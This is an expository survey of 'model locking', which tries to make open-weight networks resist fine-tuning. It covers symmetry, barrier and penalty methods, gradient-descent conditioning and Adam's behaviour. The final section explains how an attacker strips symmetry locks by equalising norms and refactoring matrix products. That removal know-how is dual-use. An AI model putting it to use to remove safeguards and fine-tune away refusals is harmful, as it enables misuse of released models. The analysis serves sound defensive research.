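# Locking Neural Networks Against Fine-Tuning: Symmetry, Barrier and Penalty Methods and How They Fail

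## What it means to lock a model, and three ways of trying

Model locking is the practice of releasing a neural network's weights in a form that runs normally but is harder than usual to train further. It concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Anyone with such a model can fine-tune it by continuing its training on new data, often for a small fraction of the original training cost. Fine-tuning can teach a general language model the legal vocabulary of a small country, but it can also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. A developer can write a licence forbidding some of these uses, but *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a licence gives legal protection without technical enforcement.

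A lock would supply the technical part. Building one is hard because the recipient has every weight, can see the network's architecture, and can change either before training starts. Most methods researchers have tried interfere with gradient descent, the procedure by which networks learn, so understanding them starts with what makes gradient descent fast or slow.

### Gradient descent and curvature

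A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, the weights. To train it, a developer picks a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on some data. If one imagines an axis for every weight and lets height stand for loss, the result is a surface, the loss landscape, and training is a walk downhill on it. The training program computes the gradient, which lists the slope along every axis, and moves each weight a little way against its slope:

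θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far a given gradient moves the weights. To compute the gradient, the program runs the network forwards and then works back from the output to the input. At each layer it multiplies by the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input.

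A slope is reliable only near the point where the program measured it, so a long step overshoots where the surface bends sharply. This bending is called curvature, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes it in all directions.

A toy network with two weights, x and y, has the loss L = ½(20x² + y²). The curvature is 20 along x and 1 along y, and the minimum is at x = y = 0. The slopes are 20x and y, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − 20η and y by 1 − η. A worked example in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) uses these two curvatures and a learning rate of 0.11. At that rate, each step multiplies y by 0.89, which moves it closer to zero, but multiplies x by −1.2, so x changes sign and moves further from zero. Starting from x = y = 1, ten steps reduce y to about 0.31 and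 increase x to about 6.2.

With a learning rate of 0.05, the trouble disappears. Then x reaches zero in one step, while y shrinks by only 5 per cent per step and needs about 90 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. Suppose someone raises the steep curvature from 20 to 2,000. The learning rate has to fall in proportion, to 0.0005, and y needs about 9,200 steps to fall as far, even though its own curvature has not changed.

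On a bowl-shaped (quadratic) loss, gradient descent diverges along any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the classical guarantee that the loss falls at every step as long as η stays below 2/λ, where λ is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, or the largest curvature in any direction. The ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, which was first 20 and then 2,000 in the toy example, is the Hessian's condition number. For well-behaved bowl-shaped losses, the textbook bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to it.

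A separate learning rate for every direction would solve the problem in the toy case. In a real network, each steep direction involves millions of weights, and the full Hessian has one row per weight, so it is too large to compute in practice. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight, which reduces the effect of bad scaling but doesn't eliminate it.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on curvature after finding problems with two alternatives. The first is to leave the weights in a bad valley that gradient descent cannot escape, but such valleys are rare in deep networks and very hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the updates. The second is to move the released weights farther from any good solution for a new task, but pretrained weights tend to lie close to such solutions already,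 and methods designed to push them away have not worked. Higher curvature forces the person fine-tuning to use a smaller learning rate, and with enough curvature the updates become numerically ineffective. Momentum helps the attacker somewhat, because under Nesterov's accelerated method, the best possible among methods that use only gradients, the number of steps grows with the square root of the curvature bound.

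*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) restates a 2021 finding that large networks often cross the 2/λ boundary during training without becoming unstable. Proving that a change to the weights raises the curvature therefore gives a reason to expect slower fine-tuning, but researchers still have to measure how much slower it is.

### All fine-tuning, or only the harmful kind

The first work in this area had a narrower aim than locking. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) wanted to publish a model that adapts easily to desired tasks but so badly to harmful ones that an adversary would rather start from scratch. They distinguished between increasing the amount of data the adversary needs and increasing the amount of computation. In a small demonstration, they kept a language model usable for classifying people's professions while making it hard to retrain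 for identifying their gender. In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same standard, training from scratch, for a list of restricted domains chosen by the defender, and called the approach "non-fine-tunable learning".

People who worry about misuse but value open release tend to want this selective kind of resistance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists fine-tuning among the ways malicious users can undo a model's safety training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that thousands of open-weight text models exist in versions tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. But fine-tuning also helps ordinary users. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight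 AI Risk Management Framework*, say one benefit of open weights is that people can fine-tune them for languages with little training data, for regional contexts and for specialised professional work that a large developer might never address.

Selective resistance, however, requires the defender to specify in advance what counts as harmful, and to have data or a training objective for each such task. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call it unrealistic to assume the defender can do this, since a developer cannot know what strangers will do with a released model. A lock doesn't rely on that assumption, because it is meant to make every adaptation harder, whatever the data.

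The term "model locking" in this sense goes back to a 2025 workshop paper, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, in which Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues proposed to lock training "globally", on any downstream task. They compared the idea to digital rights management, the technology that stops buyers copying films and music. The word "locking" has another use in computer vision, where *Staining and Locking Computer Vision Models Without Retraining* (Sutton, 2025) adds to a model a disruptor that a detector has to deactivate. Sakamoto and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues with arriving independently at the related notion of "non-fine-tunability". Deng and colleagues had used that term in 2024 for restricted domains, while Wang and colleagues applied it to all domains.

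The comparison with digital rights management fits the motives, because locking appeals both to developers who want to protect an investment and to those who fear misuse. Wang and colleagues cite both concerns: once the weights are out, others can adapt them cheaply and take value that would otherwise go to the developer, and if someone retrains the model on violent or illegal material, the results may still carry the developer's name. In their scheme, the developer keeps a secret that lets trusted parties fine-tune the model more successfully than strangers can, though in the experiments it restored only part of the fine-tuning performance lost to the lock.

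People without such a secret can still run a locked model, inspect it and move it to other hardware, but the lock makes fine-tuning harder for a translator working on a neglected language and a criminal alike. Sakamoto and colleagues openly accept this as a consequence of a defence that attackers cannot avoid by choosing a different malicious dataset. The lock would also hinder researchers who test how a model behaves after tampering. It does not block clever prompting, an important route to misuse that Henderson and colleagues noted can produce harmful output without any training.

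### The attacker and the locking factor

How strong a lock must be depends on whom it is meant to stop. Rosati and colleagues (2026) distinguish a "safety regime", where the aim is to prevent accidents and harden existing safeguards against users who are not trying to break them, from a "security regime", where attackers are motivated. A modest obstacle may be worth having in the safety regime. Sakamoto and colleagues, in a May 2026 paper from Apple, write their definition for the security regime.

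They start from an ordinary pretrained model f with weights θ₀. A locking mechanism M takes the model, its weights and some private information s, such as a random matrix, and produces a new model g with weights θ′:

g(·; θ′) = M(f, θ₀, s)

The developer publishes g and θ′ and keeps s. The architecture of g may differ from that of f.

The attacker has the published weights and knows how M works, but doesn't know s. This assumption follows Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer, who held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The analogy fits a lock less well, because anybody can run a locked model, whereas an encrypted file is useless without the key. The attacker can therefore observe the complete function that the lock is supposed to protect, and needs only to find a convenient set of weights that computes it, which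 may not require recovering s.

A third assumption limits the attacker's budget to well below the cost of building a comparable unlocked model. An attacker with a larger budget could pretrain one or distil it from g, which means training a fresh network to imitate g's outputs. Distillation uses only those outputs, so no arrangement of g's weights can prevent it. Sakamoto and colleagues put the costs of pretraining and distillation at the same order of magnitude. Rosati and colleagues also exclude attackers with budgets this large.

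Within that budget the attacker may do anything: fine-tune the whole model, retrain some modules, transform the weights algebraically first, or combine these. Sakamoto and colleagues define the cost of adapting g to a task T up to a performance level p as

C_T(g → p) = min C(A), over all attack strategies A for which perf_T(A(g)) ≥ p

The definition uses the minimum because the attacker chooses the method. Suppose that fine-tuning the original model for some task takes 10 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), and that the same procedure takes 1,000 on the locked model. If the attacker can instead repair the weights in 5 GPU-hours and then fine-tune normally for 10, adaptation takes 15 GPU-hours, so the lock increases the compute needed by a factor of only 1.5 rather than 100. If an attack works only at an unusual batch size or learning rate, the compute used to find that setting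 also counts towards the total.

Henderson and colleagues had the core of this in 2022, when they described an adversary who searches a set of adaptation procedures for the best one. The new definition adds a number. A mechanism achieves model locking with locking factor κ > 1 and tolerance ε > 0 if it meets two conditions:

- Preserved utility: L(g) < L(f) + ε for the loss L of every downstream task, so the published model is nearly as good as the original at everything.
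- Amplified cost: C_T(g → p) ≥ κ · C_T(f → p) for every task T and every target p, with cost in GPU-hours.

κ is the effort needed to adapt the locked model divided by the effort needed to adapt the original, and a mechanism gets credit only for the factor that holds for all tasks. The ratio excludes the defender's effort in locking the model, since the defender does this only once.

No experiment can establish that a model meets this definition. The definition covers every task, but benchmarks test only a few, and each attack that researchers try gives an upper limit on the minimum, because a faster attack may exist that nobody has thought of. If a paper reports that fine-tuning a locked model took fifty times as long, κ is probably no more than fifty.

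An attacker can always distil a substitute and adapt that instead, so κ cannot rise much above 1 + C_distill / C_T(f → p), where C_distill is the cost of the substitute. The fraction may be enormous for a light adaptation, such as removing refusals, but it is small for an ambitious one, where ordinary fine-tuning already costs a fair share of what a new model would. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, and that a defence can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult.

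Open release also lets an attacker share a repaired model, which κ does not capture. Suppose that repairing the weights in the example takes 490 GPU-hours instead of 5. A single attacker now needs 500 in all, and κ could be as high as 50. But if the attacker uploads the repaired model, everyone who downloads it can fine-tune it in the ordinary 10 GPU-hours. If a hundred people do so, the average, including the repair, is about 15. Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark on their definition, which compares single adaptations. Tse and colleagues describe it as a practical risk of open weights, since one modification can give many users a model with broken safeguards. A lock that an attacker can remove as a whole therefore has to make removal take a prohibitive amount of compute, whereas a lock that adds compute to every training run can add less, provided that nobody can remove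 it.

### Three families of locks

Sakamoto and colleagues sort the existing approaches into symmetry-based, barrier-based and penalty-based locks. A defender who takes their two conditions in order would probably try symmetries first, because they preserve utility perfectly. A weight symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. For example, with suitable activation functions between two layers, a defender can multiply the first layer's weights by a hundredth and the second's by a hundred without changing the outputs. The lopsided weights create steep and shallow directions that slow down gradient descent. But the known symmetries are simple enough that an attacker can compute a canonical form, one standard choice among all the weight settings that give the same function, without learning which setting the defender started from.

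This is the argument for embedding the defence through training instead, so that no formula reverses it. One option is a barrier module, a part placed in the network that leaves the outputs nearly unchanged but has a Jacobian that makes gradients vanish, explode or mislead on their way back. The other option adds no part at all. The defender searches for weights that perform well and train badly, which as an optimisation problem reads

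maximise Ω(θ) subject to L(θ) < L(θ₀) + ε

where the penalty Ω is some quantity that stands for the difficulty of fine-tuning, such as the total curvature.

| Family | What the defender changes | What is meant to stop the attacker | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Rewrites the weights by a weight symmetry, for example scaling one layer down and the next up | Badly scaled weights raise the condition number, so descent becomes slow or unstable | The attacker computes a canonical form at negligible cost |
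| Barrier | Inserts or replaces a module, keeping the outputs nearly the same | The module's Jacobian spoils the gradient for earlier layers | The attacker removes or reverses a module that is separable or hand-made; one hidden well enough to survive tends to cost the model quality |
| Penalty | Trains the weights to maximise Ω while holding performance | The landscape around the released weights is badly shaped | The defender's own gradient descent fails to reach such weights, and the attacker has the same gradient information |

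The last column follows Sakamoto and colleagues, who have a stake in the comparison because they propose their own method, DLR-Lock. It replaces parts of the network with equivalents that need few resources to run but many to differentiate, and they use the failings of the three families to argue for it. Their objections vary in strength. The objection to symmetries is algebra that a reader can check on paper. The objection to penalties rests on an experiment on a very small network with simple stand-ins for Ω, which is suggestive, but a cleverer search might still succeed. The objection to barriers rests mostly on a tension between hiding a module and keeping the model good, and they don't prove that no module could do both. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which is independent work, gives grounds for doubting trained defences in general. It presents several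 case studies and cautions against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state.

Some methods don't fit neatly into one category. SpecDef, a spectral deformation method from Rosati and colleagues, enlarges some of a weight matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches its principal input directions. Sakamoto and colleagues classify it as a penalty method, with the sum of the largest singular values as Ω. In the 2026 paper by Rosati and colleagues, however, it rewrites the weights explicitly and adds a compensating layer to keep the function unchanged, which makes it a symmetry method. SOPHON fits the penalty formula if Ω is the loss that remains after simulated fine-tuning, although it targets a few restricted domains rather than fine-tuning in general. The hidden mask of Wang and colleagues, a secret choice of which weights to train during pretraining,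 is harder to classify. It inserts no module, yet it is meant to obstruct fine-tuning through curvature along directions that pretraining never touched.

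## How rescaling and basis changes slow training

A symmetry lock does not reduce the model's quality, but the defender can use only the symmetries that the architecture has. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists them for each component. The ones that matter here are rescaling, reordering and changes of basis.

### Changes that leave the outputs alone

The activation function ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) for any positive a. A defender can therefore divide a hidden unit's incoming weights by a and multiply its outgoing weights by a without changing what the network computes. If the unit has a bias, a constant added before the activation, the defender must divide that by a as well. The defender can choose a different a for each hidden unit.

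This works only for activations that scale in the same way. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) rules out GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, for this reason. For tanh, an S-shaped activation, Zhao and colleagues list only a sign flip on both sides of the unit.

The defender can also reorder the hidden units in a layer without changing the network's output, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of h units has h! possible orders. Reordering is useless as a lock, though, because the network still learns exactly as fast as the original. Each gradient moves with its weight, and the usual optimisers apply the same rule to every weight regardless of position.

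There is more freedom where two linear maps follow each other with no activation between them. For any invertible matrix A,

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) = W₂W₁

so the defender can publish AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ in place of W₁ and W₂. This is a change of basis: the vector between the two maps carries the same information in different coordinates. If that vector has h entries, A has h² numbers to choose.

Rescaling and reordering are special cases of this, and so are rotations. A rotation does nothing to slow plain gradient descent, because the Hessian keeps all its curvatures and only their directions turn. To do damage, A has to stretch or shrink, which means that some of its singular values must be far from 1. (Adam works coordinate by coordinate, so a rotation does change its path, though not necessarily for the worse.)

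### What a current transformer allows

Most current language models don't have a plain ReLU layer. In the LLaMA and Qwen families, the feed-forward part of each transformer block is a SwiGLU block, which computes

FFN(x) = W_down((W_up x) ⊙ σ(W_gate x))

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and σ is SiLU, another smooth activation that doesn't scale as ReLU does. The defender therefore can't rescale the gate. But the path through W_up is linear when the gate's values are fixed, so the defender can multiply W_up by a factor and divide W_down by the same factor. Kim states this for one factor per block. Each channel, or vector entry, can also have its own factor, because ⊙ keeps the channels separate.

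A general change of basis fails here for two reasons given in *GaugeQuant* (2026). SiLU acts on each channel separately, while a rotation mixes channels, and the entry-by-entry product of two rotated vectors differs from the rotation of their product. The paper is about quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Quantisation researchers use the same symmetries for the opposite purpose, to make a model easier to handle, and have worked out in detail which symmetries current architectures permit.

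The other part of a transformer block is attention, which moves information between tokens (roughly, fragments of words). An attention head uses three matrices to turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the second token's value goes into the first token's result. A fourth matrix, the output projection, then transforms that result. Since the head only takes weighted averages of the values, the defender can multiply the value matrix by any invertible A and the output matrix by A⁻¹ without changing the head's output.

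Queries and keys allow equally general changes of basis if the model takes their dot product directly, because only that product matters. Most current models, however, first apply rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. A change of basis then cancels only if it commutes with all these rotations.

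Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, for almost all weights, this leaves one scaled rotation in each two-dimensional plane. Value-output changes stay fully general. *FPTQuant* (2025) shows how to merge the permitted changes into the query and key weights, and notes that a reflection within a plane would not work. *WUSH-KV* (2026) explains that the planes can't mix either, as long as their speeds differ. But the defender can still stretch different planes by different amounts, which is the useful part for a lock. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the remaining freedom "generally anisotropic" for this reason.

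Some models, including Qwen3, also normalise queries and keys before applying RoPE. They divide each vector by its root-mean-square size and multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. *WUSH-KV* finds that if the gains stay fixed and have no special pattern, the only changes that can pass through both the normalisation and RoPE are sign flips of whole planes, which do not affect training speed.

However, normalisation removes the query's overall length, so a defender can multiply a head's query matrix by any positive number without compensating elsewhere (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero). A defender who can also change the gains has other options, such as raising the two query gains in a plane and lowering the two key gains by the same factor.

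The table counts the freedom left in each place, taking a head with 128 coordinates as the example.

| Pair of matrices | Exact changes | Continuous choices |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU up and down | A factor for each channel; any reordering of channels | One per channel |
| Value and output | Any invertible matrix and its inverse | 16,384 per head |
| Query and key, no RoPE | Any invertible matrix and its matching inverse | 16,384 per head |
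| Query and key, with RoPE | A scaled rotation in each of 64 planes | 128 per head |
| Query and key, with RoPE and normalisation, gains fixed | Sign flips of planes; a positive factor on either matrix | 2 per head |

In many models, several query heads share one key head and one value head to save memory. The heads in such a group must also share their changes of basis, which lowers the totals.

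### Two weights and a learning rate

Rescaling and basis changes preserve a network's outputs but alter its gradients. If a defender multiplies one matrix of a pair by a and divides its partner by a, the chain rule divides the first matrix's gradient by a and multiplies the second's by a. The enlarged matrix then needs bigger steps to have the same effect, but gradient descent takes smaller ones.

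The smallest example has two weights. The model's output is w₂w₁, both weights are 1, and the target is 1.1. With the loss L = (w₂w₁ − 1.1)², the gradients are

∂L/∂w₁ = 2(w₂w₁ − 1.1)w₂

∂L/∂w₂ = 2(w₂w₁ − 1.1)w₁

Both gradients equal −0.2 at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves each weight to 1.02 and the output to 1.0404. After nine steps, the output is within 0.001 of the target.

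The locked copy has w₁ = 0.01 and w₂ = 100. Its output is still 1, but the gradients are −20 for w₁ and −0.002 for w₂. One step at the same learning rate of 0.1 moves w₁ from 0.01 to 2.01 and barely changes w₂, so the output rises to 201. The next step takes the output to about −78,000.

Now suppose the attacker lowers the learning rate to 0.00005. The first step moves w₁ by 0.001, to 0.011, and the output becomes 1.1, correct to eight decimal places. The attacker can calculate this rate from the curvature along w₁, which is 2w₂², or 20,000, because a learning rate of one over the curvature reaches the bottom of a parabola in one step. An attacker who knows nothing about curvature can start at 0.1 and keep dividing the rate by ten. The fifth rate, 0.00001, works, and training then takes 21 steps.

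The original model can also fit the target in one step, at a learning rate of about 0.244. Once the attacker has found a good rate for each copy, the lock no longer slows training, so retuning is enough to defeat a lock on a single pair.

Locking one pair does slow training when a second pair shares its learning rate. Suppose the model has two more weights, both 1, with their own target of 1.1, and the defender doesn't change them. The locked pair still becomes unstable at any rate above about 0.0001. At 0.00005 it fits in one step, but the second pair now needs about 21,000 steps to come within 0.001 of its target, up from nine before the lock.

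A lasting slowdown therefore requires many mismatched scales under one learning rate, and a transformer has many places to put them. Using a different factor for each SwiGLU channel puts the mismatch inside single matrices, so giving each matrix its own learning rate would not remove it. An attacker who reads the weights can still rebalance the pairs before training, but one who only tunes the learning rate has to compromise between the scales.

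### How fast the condition number grows

Sakamoto and colleagues prove a result for matrices that makes the damage look severe. Their problem is to find two d × d matrices whose product equals a fixed matrix M, using the loss

ℓ(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂ − M‖²

where the double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squared entries. The defender replaces W₁ by W₁/a and W₂ by aW₂. Proposition C.1 assumes that both matrices have full rank, meaning that none of their singular values is zero, as is practically certain for random starting weights. It then gives the following bound for the Hessian H̃ of the rescaled problem:

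cond(H̃) ≥ a⁴ · σ_max(W₂)² / σ_min(W₁)²

Here σ_max and σ_min are a matrix's largest and smallest singular values. With a = 100, the factor a⁴ is a hundred million.

The proof looks at the two matrices separately. With the second matrix held fixed, the loss is quadratic in the first, and the relevant block of the Hessian is

2a²(W₂W₂ᵀ) ⊗ I

The symbol ⊗ (the Kronecker product) means here that the same curvatures repeat for every row of the first matrix. The largest curvature in this block is 2a²σ_max(W₂)², and the whole Hessian must have a curvature at least as large, since it includes all these directions and more. With the first matrix held fixed instead, the block is

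(2/a²) I ⊗ (W₁ᵀW₁)

and its smallest curvature is (2/a²)σ_min(W₁)². The proof takes this as an upper limit on the smallest singular value of the whole Hessian. Dividing one by the other gives a² · a² = a⁴.

The step that limits the smallest singular value is valid when no curvature is negative. Away from a minimum, this loss can curve downwards in some directions, so the smallest singular value may not satisfy that limit. For example, the exact inequality fails when d = 1, both weights equal 1 and M = 0. For large a, the condition number is then close to a⁴/3, below the stated bound of a⁴.

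Rescaling multiplies the Hessian on both sides by a diagonal matrix with entries a for the first factor and 1/a for the second. If the Hessian is invertible, one of its blocks grows as a² and, barring special cases, so does a block of its inverse. The condition number is the product of the norms of these two matrices, so it still grows at least as fast as a⁴, up to a constant factor.

At an exact fit, where W₁W₂ = M, the symmetry makes the Hessian non-invertible. Any change of basis turns one exact fit into another, so the solutions form a continuous surface on which the loss is zero, as Zhao and colleagues describe for linear networks. The curvature along that surface is also zero, which makes the condition number infinite for both the original and the locked copy. The proposition therefore can't be used to distinguish them.

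Flat directions of this kind don't delay anyone, because moving along them wouldn't reduce the loss. What counts is how quickly the error shrinks in the other directions. For small steps, one can split the error W₁W₂ − M into components, one for each pairing of a singular value σᵢ of W₂ with a singular value σⱼ of W₁. In the locked problem, each step of gradient descent removes roughly this fraction of a component:

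2η(a²σᵢ(W₂)² + σⱼ(W₁)²/a²)

When a is large, the second term hardly matters, and the ratio between the fastest and slowest components approaches σ_max(W₂)²/σ_min(W₂)², which doesn't depend on a. After a point, making a uniform rescaling more extreme therefore stops slowing training further, provided the attacker lowers the learning rate to match.

In terms of the original weights, the lock makes W₁ learn a² times faster and W₂ a² times more slowly. If the attacker divides the learning rate by a², W₁ returns to its normal speed and W₂ becomes a⁴ times slower than normal, which for a = 100 leaves it effectively frozen. The a⁴ in the proposition is the ratio between these two speeds. How much this hinders the attacker depends on whether training W₁ alone is enough to learn the new task.

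In the two-weight example, w₁ could. The condition number at the start rises from 19 to about 500 million, but the retuned model still reaches its target in one step. Sakamoto and colleagues say that the proposition shows only worse conditioning. They take the link to slower convergence from the textbook bound for bowl-shaped losses, which doesn't cover matrix factorisation.

### Gradient descent and Adam on the same problem

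They also ran the factorisation with d = 64 and a = 100, drawing the entries of M, W₁ and W₂ independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/64. They trained from both the balanced and the rescaled weights, using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, each at three learning rates and over five random seeds.

With SGD on the rescaled weights, training diverged immediately at the two larger learning rates. At the smallest, it was stable, but the loss levelled off orders of magnitude above the best result from the balanced start. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute this plateau to the enlarged W₂, whose gradient is a hundred times smaller than before, so W₂ barely moves while W₁ settles at the best value for that W₂.

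The level stretch is probably very slow progress rather than a true floor. A random square matrix is almost always invertible, so for a fixed W₂ some W₁ still fits M exactly. But a random 64 × 64 matrix has a few very small singular values, and once W₂ is effectively frozen, the error components that involve them shrink slowly. From the balanced start, a component is slow only if both matrices have a small singular value there, which is much rarer. The single weight w₂ had no weak directions, so freezing it did no harm.

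The experiment tried only three learning rates, so a finer search might have done somewhat better. Still, it shows that retuning the learning rate, which completely undoes the lock for two numbers, can leave a real slowdown for two matrices, even when the defender uses the same factor everywhere.

Adam converged from the rescaled weights at all three learning rates, though more slowly than from the balanced ones. The reason lies in its update rule. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and computes

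θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a defender makes a weight's gradients a hundred times larger, m and √v both grow a hundredfold and the step stays the same. Adam therefore ignores the part of the lock that blows up plain gradient descent.

In the two-weight example, Adam's first step moves every weight by η, whatever the size of its gradient. At a learning rate of 0.1, the locked copy's output reaches about 11, compared with 201 under gradient descent, and the size of later steps stays bounded. At 0.001, a common default for Adam, w₁ goes from 0.01 to 0.011 and the locked copy fits almost perfectly in one step. The original needs at least 49 steps at that rate because each of its weights has to move much further.

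Locking also changes the learning rate that fits in one step less under Adam than under gradient descent. For gradient descent, this rate falls from about 0.244 in the original model to 0.00005 in the locked copy, a factor of roughly 4,900. For Adam, it falls from about 0.049 to 0.001, a factor of 49. A learning rate chosen for the original model is therefore far more likely to work on the locked copy under Adam.

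Kim derives the general rule that when a defender multiplies a matrix by a and divides its partner by a, plain gradient descent changes the enlarged matrix a² times less relative to its size, and the shrunken one a² times more. With Adam (taking ε as zero), each of these factors is only a. The ratio between the two matrices' relative changes therefore shifts by a² instead of a⁴, which for a = 100 is ten thousand instead of a hundred million.

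Rescaling still somewhat distorts training under Adam, because Adam gives both matrices the same steps as before. To follow the original path, the enlarged matrix would need steps a times larger and its partner steps a times smaller. Kim proves that the standard optimisers, including gradient descent, AdamW (a common variant of Adam) and Lion (which uses only the sign of each update), do not keep two rescaled copies of a model equivalent under a shared learning rate. An extreme rescaling can also push the enlarged matrix's gradients below ε, which shrinks Adam's steps.

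Tests on language models show how much of the slowdown survives. Kim gave each layer its own scale, multiplying one matrix of a pair by e^(0.2ℓ) in layer ℓ and dividing the other by the same number, which reaches a factor of about 100 in the deepest layer of a 24-layer model. In a model of that depth with 101 million parameters, rescaling only the query-key pairs before 30,000 steps of AdamW raised the final perplexity from 22.88 to 23.28. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

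The effect was larger when the edit covered all the pairs of an already trained model, which is closer to what a lock would do. Kim trained a 124-million-parameter model with SwiGLU and RoPE for 10,000 steps, reset the optimiser, and trained for another 5,000 steps from both the original weights and a rescaled copy. The two had practically the same loss at the restart, but the original finished at a perplexity of 20.84 and the rescaled copy at 24.62, averaged over seven seeds.

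With Lion, a similar edit made before training raised the final perplexity of the 101-million-parameter model from 24.15 to 58.32. The choice of optimiser therefore matters a good deal, and rescaling can still harm training when the optimiser ignores the size of the gradient.

These runs used the same learning rate for both copies, so they show what happens to someone who follows the usual recipe but do not measure κ. In the 124-million-parameter test, rebalancing the pairs at the restart and every 50 steps after that brought the final perplexity back to 20.85.

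## How an attacker who reads the weights undoes a symmetry lock

The simplest attack on a symmetry lock is to rebalance the weights. Before training, the attacker uses the same symmetry as the defender to move the weights to a setting that trains well. Sakamoto and colleagues sketch one version for locks that rescale weights and another for locks that insert matrices, and both require almost no computation.

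### Equalising the norms

A rescaled pair is usually easy to spot, because one matrix is much larger than its partner. The measure of size here is the Frobenius norm ‖W‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a pair W₁ and W₂, the attacker computes

c = √(‖W₁‖ / ‖W₂‖)

and replaces W₁ by W₁/c and W₂ by cW₂. Both matrices then have the same norm, and the outputs stay the same because this is just one more rescaling. In the earlier two-weight example, the locked weights 0.01 and 100 become 1 and 1.

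Kim proves that each pair has exactly one rescaling with equal norms, so the attacker gets the same weights whatever factor the defender chose. If the defender multiplied W₁ by a and divided W₂ by a, the ratio of their norms was multiplied by a², and its square root, c, was multiplied by a. Dividing W₁ by c therefore cancels a.

Query and key norms can become unequal without a lock. In Pythia 410M, an openly released language model, Kim found that they had drifted apart during pretraining by a factor of up to about 6 in deep layers. But the attacker can equalise every pair without deciding which ones look suspicious. When Kim did this throughout the training of an unedited model with 101 million parameters, the final perplexity barely changed, at 22.91 instead of 22.88.

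If the defender gave each channel its own factor, the attacker applies the formula channel by channel, comparing each row of W_up with the matching column of W_down. In a stack of plain ReLU layers, most matrices are paired with both the matrix before and the matrix after, so balancing one pair unbalances the next and the attacker must repeat the process several times. Zhao and colleagues describe an existing algorithm for this, Equi-normalization, which rescales ReLU networks to make their weights as small as possible and so improve training.

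One pass of norm balancing takes about three arithmetic operations per weight. Training takes roughly six per weight for every token, so removing the lock takes the attacker less computation than training on a single token.

### Factoring the product again

An inserted matrix can do great damage while the overall norms look normal. Take two linear maps, W₁ = W₂ = diag(2, 1), where diag lists the entries on the diagonal and all others are zero. The defender chooses A = diag(100, 0.01) and publishes

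AW₁ = diag(200, 0.01)

W₂A⁻¹ = diag(0.02, 100)

The norms of these two matrices are about 200 and 100, a smaller gap than in Pythia. But as before, the sum of two squared singular values, one from each matrix, determines how fast each component of the error shrinks. These sums range from 2 to 8 in the original model and from 0.0005 to 50,000 in the locked model, where the fastest component therefore shrinks 100 million times faster than the slowest.

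The attacker multiplies the published factors, and A cancels:

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) = W₂W₁ = diag(4, 1)

Next comes a singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as UΣVᵀ. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, while U and V only rotate or reflect. The attacker splits Σ evenly between the two new factors:

new W₂ = UΣ^(1/2), new W₁ = Σ^(1/2)Vᵀ

In the example, U and V are identity matrices and Σ is diag(4, 1), whose square root is diag(2, 1). Both new factors are therefore diag(2, 1), and the sums range from 2 to 8 again.

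Balancing each channel separately would also have worked here because A was diagonal, but it fails when A mixes channels. Suppose A instead adds 100 times the second channel to the first. Equalising the channel norms then leaves the two factors with condition numbers of about 100 and 400, compared with 2 for each of the originals. The SVD still gives diag(2, 1) for both factors, because their product is still diag(4, 1).

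Keeping A secret gives no protection, because the attacker computes the new factors from a product that doesn't contain A. The attacker still can't recover A from the published factors, because infinitely many combinations of A and original weights would produce them. In the example, the original pair could also have been diag(4, 1) and the identity matrix. The attacker recovered the true weights only because they were already balanced. With a real model, the attacker would usually get a different pair that computes the same function, which is enough for the attack.

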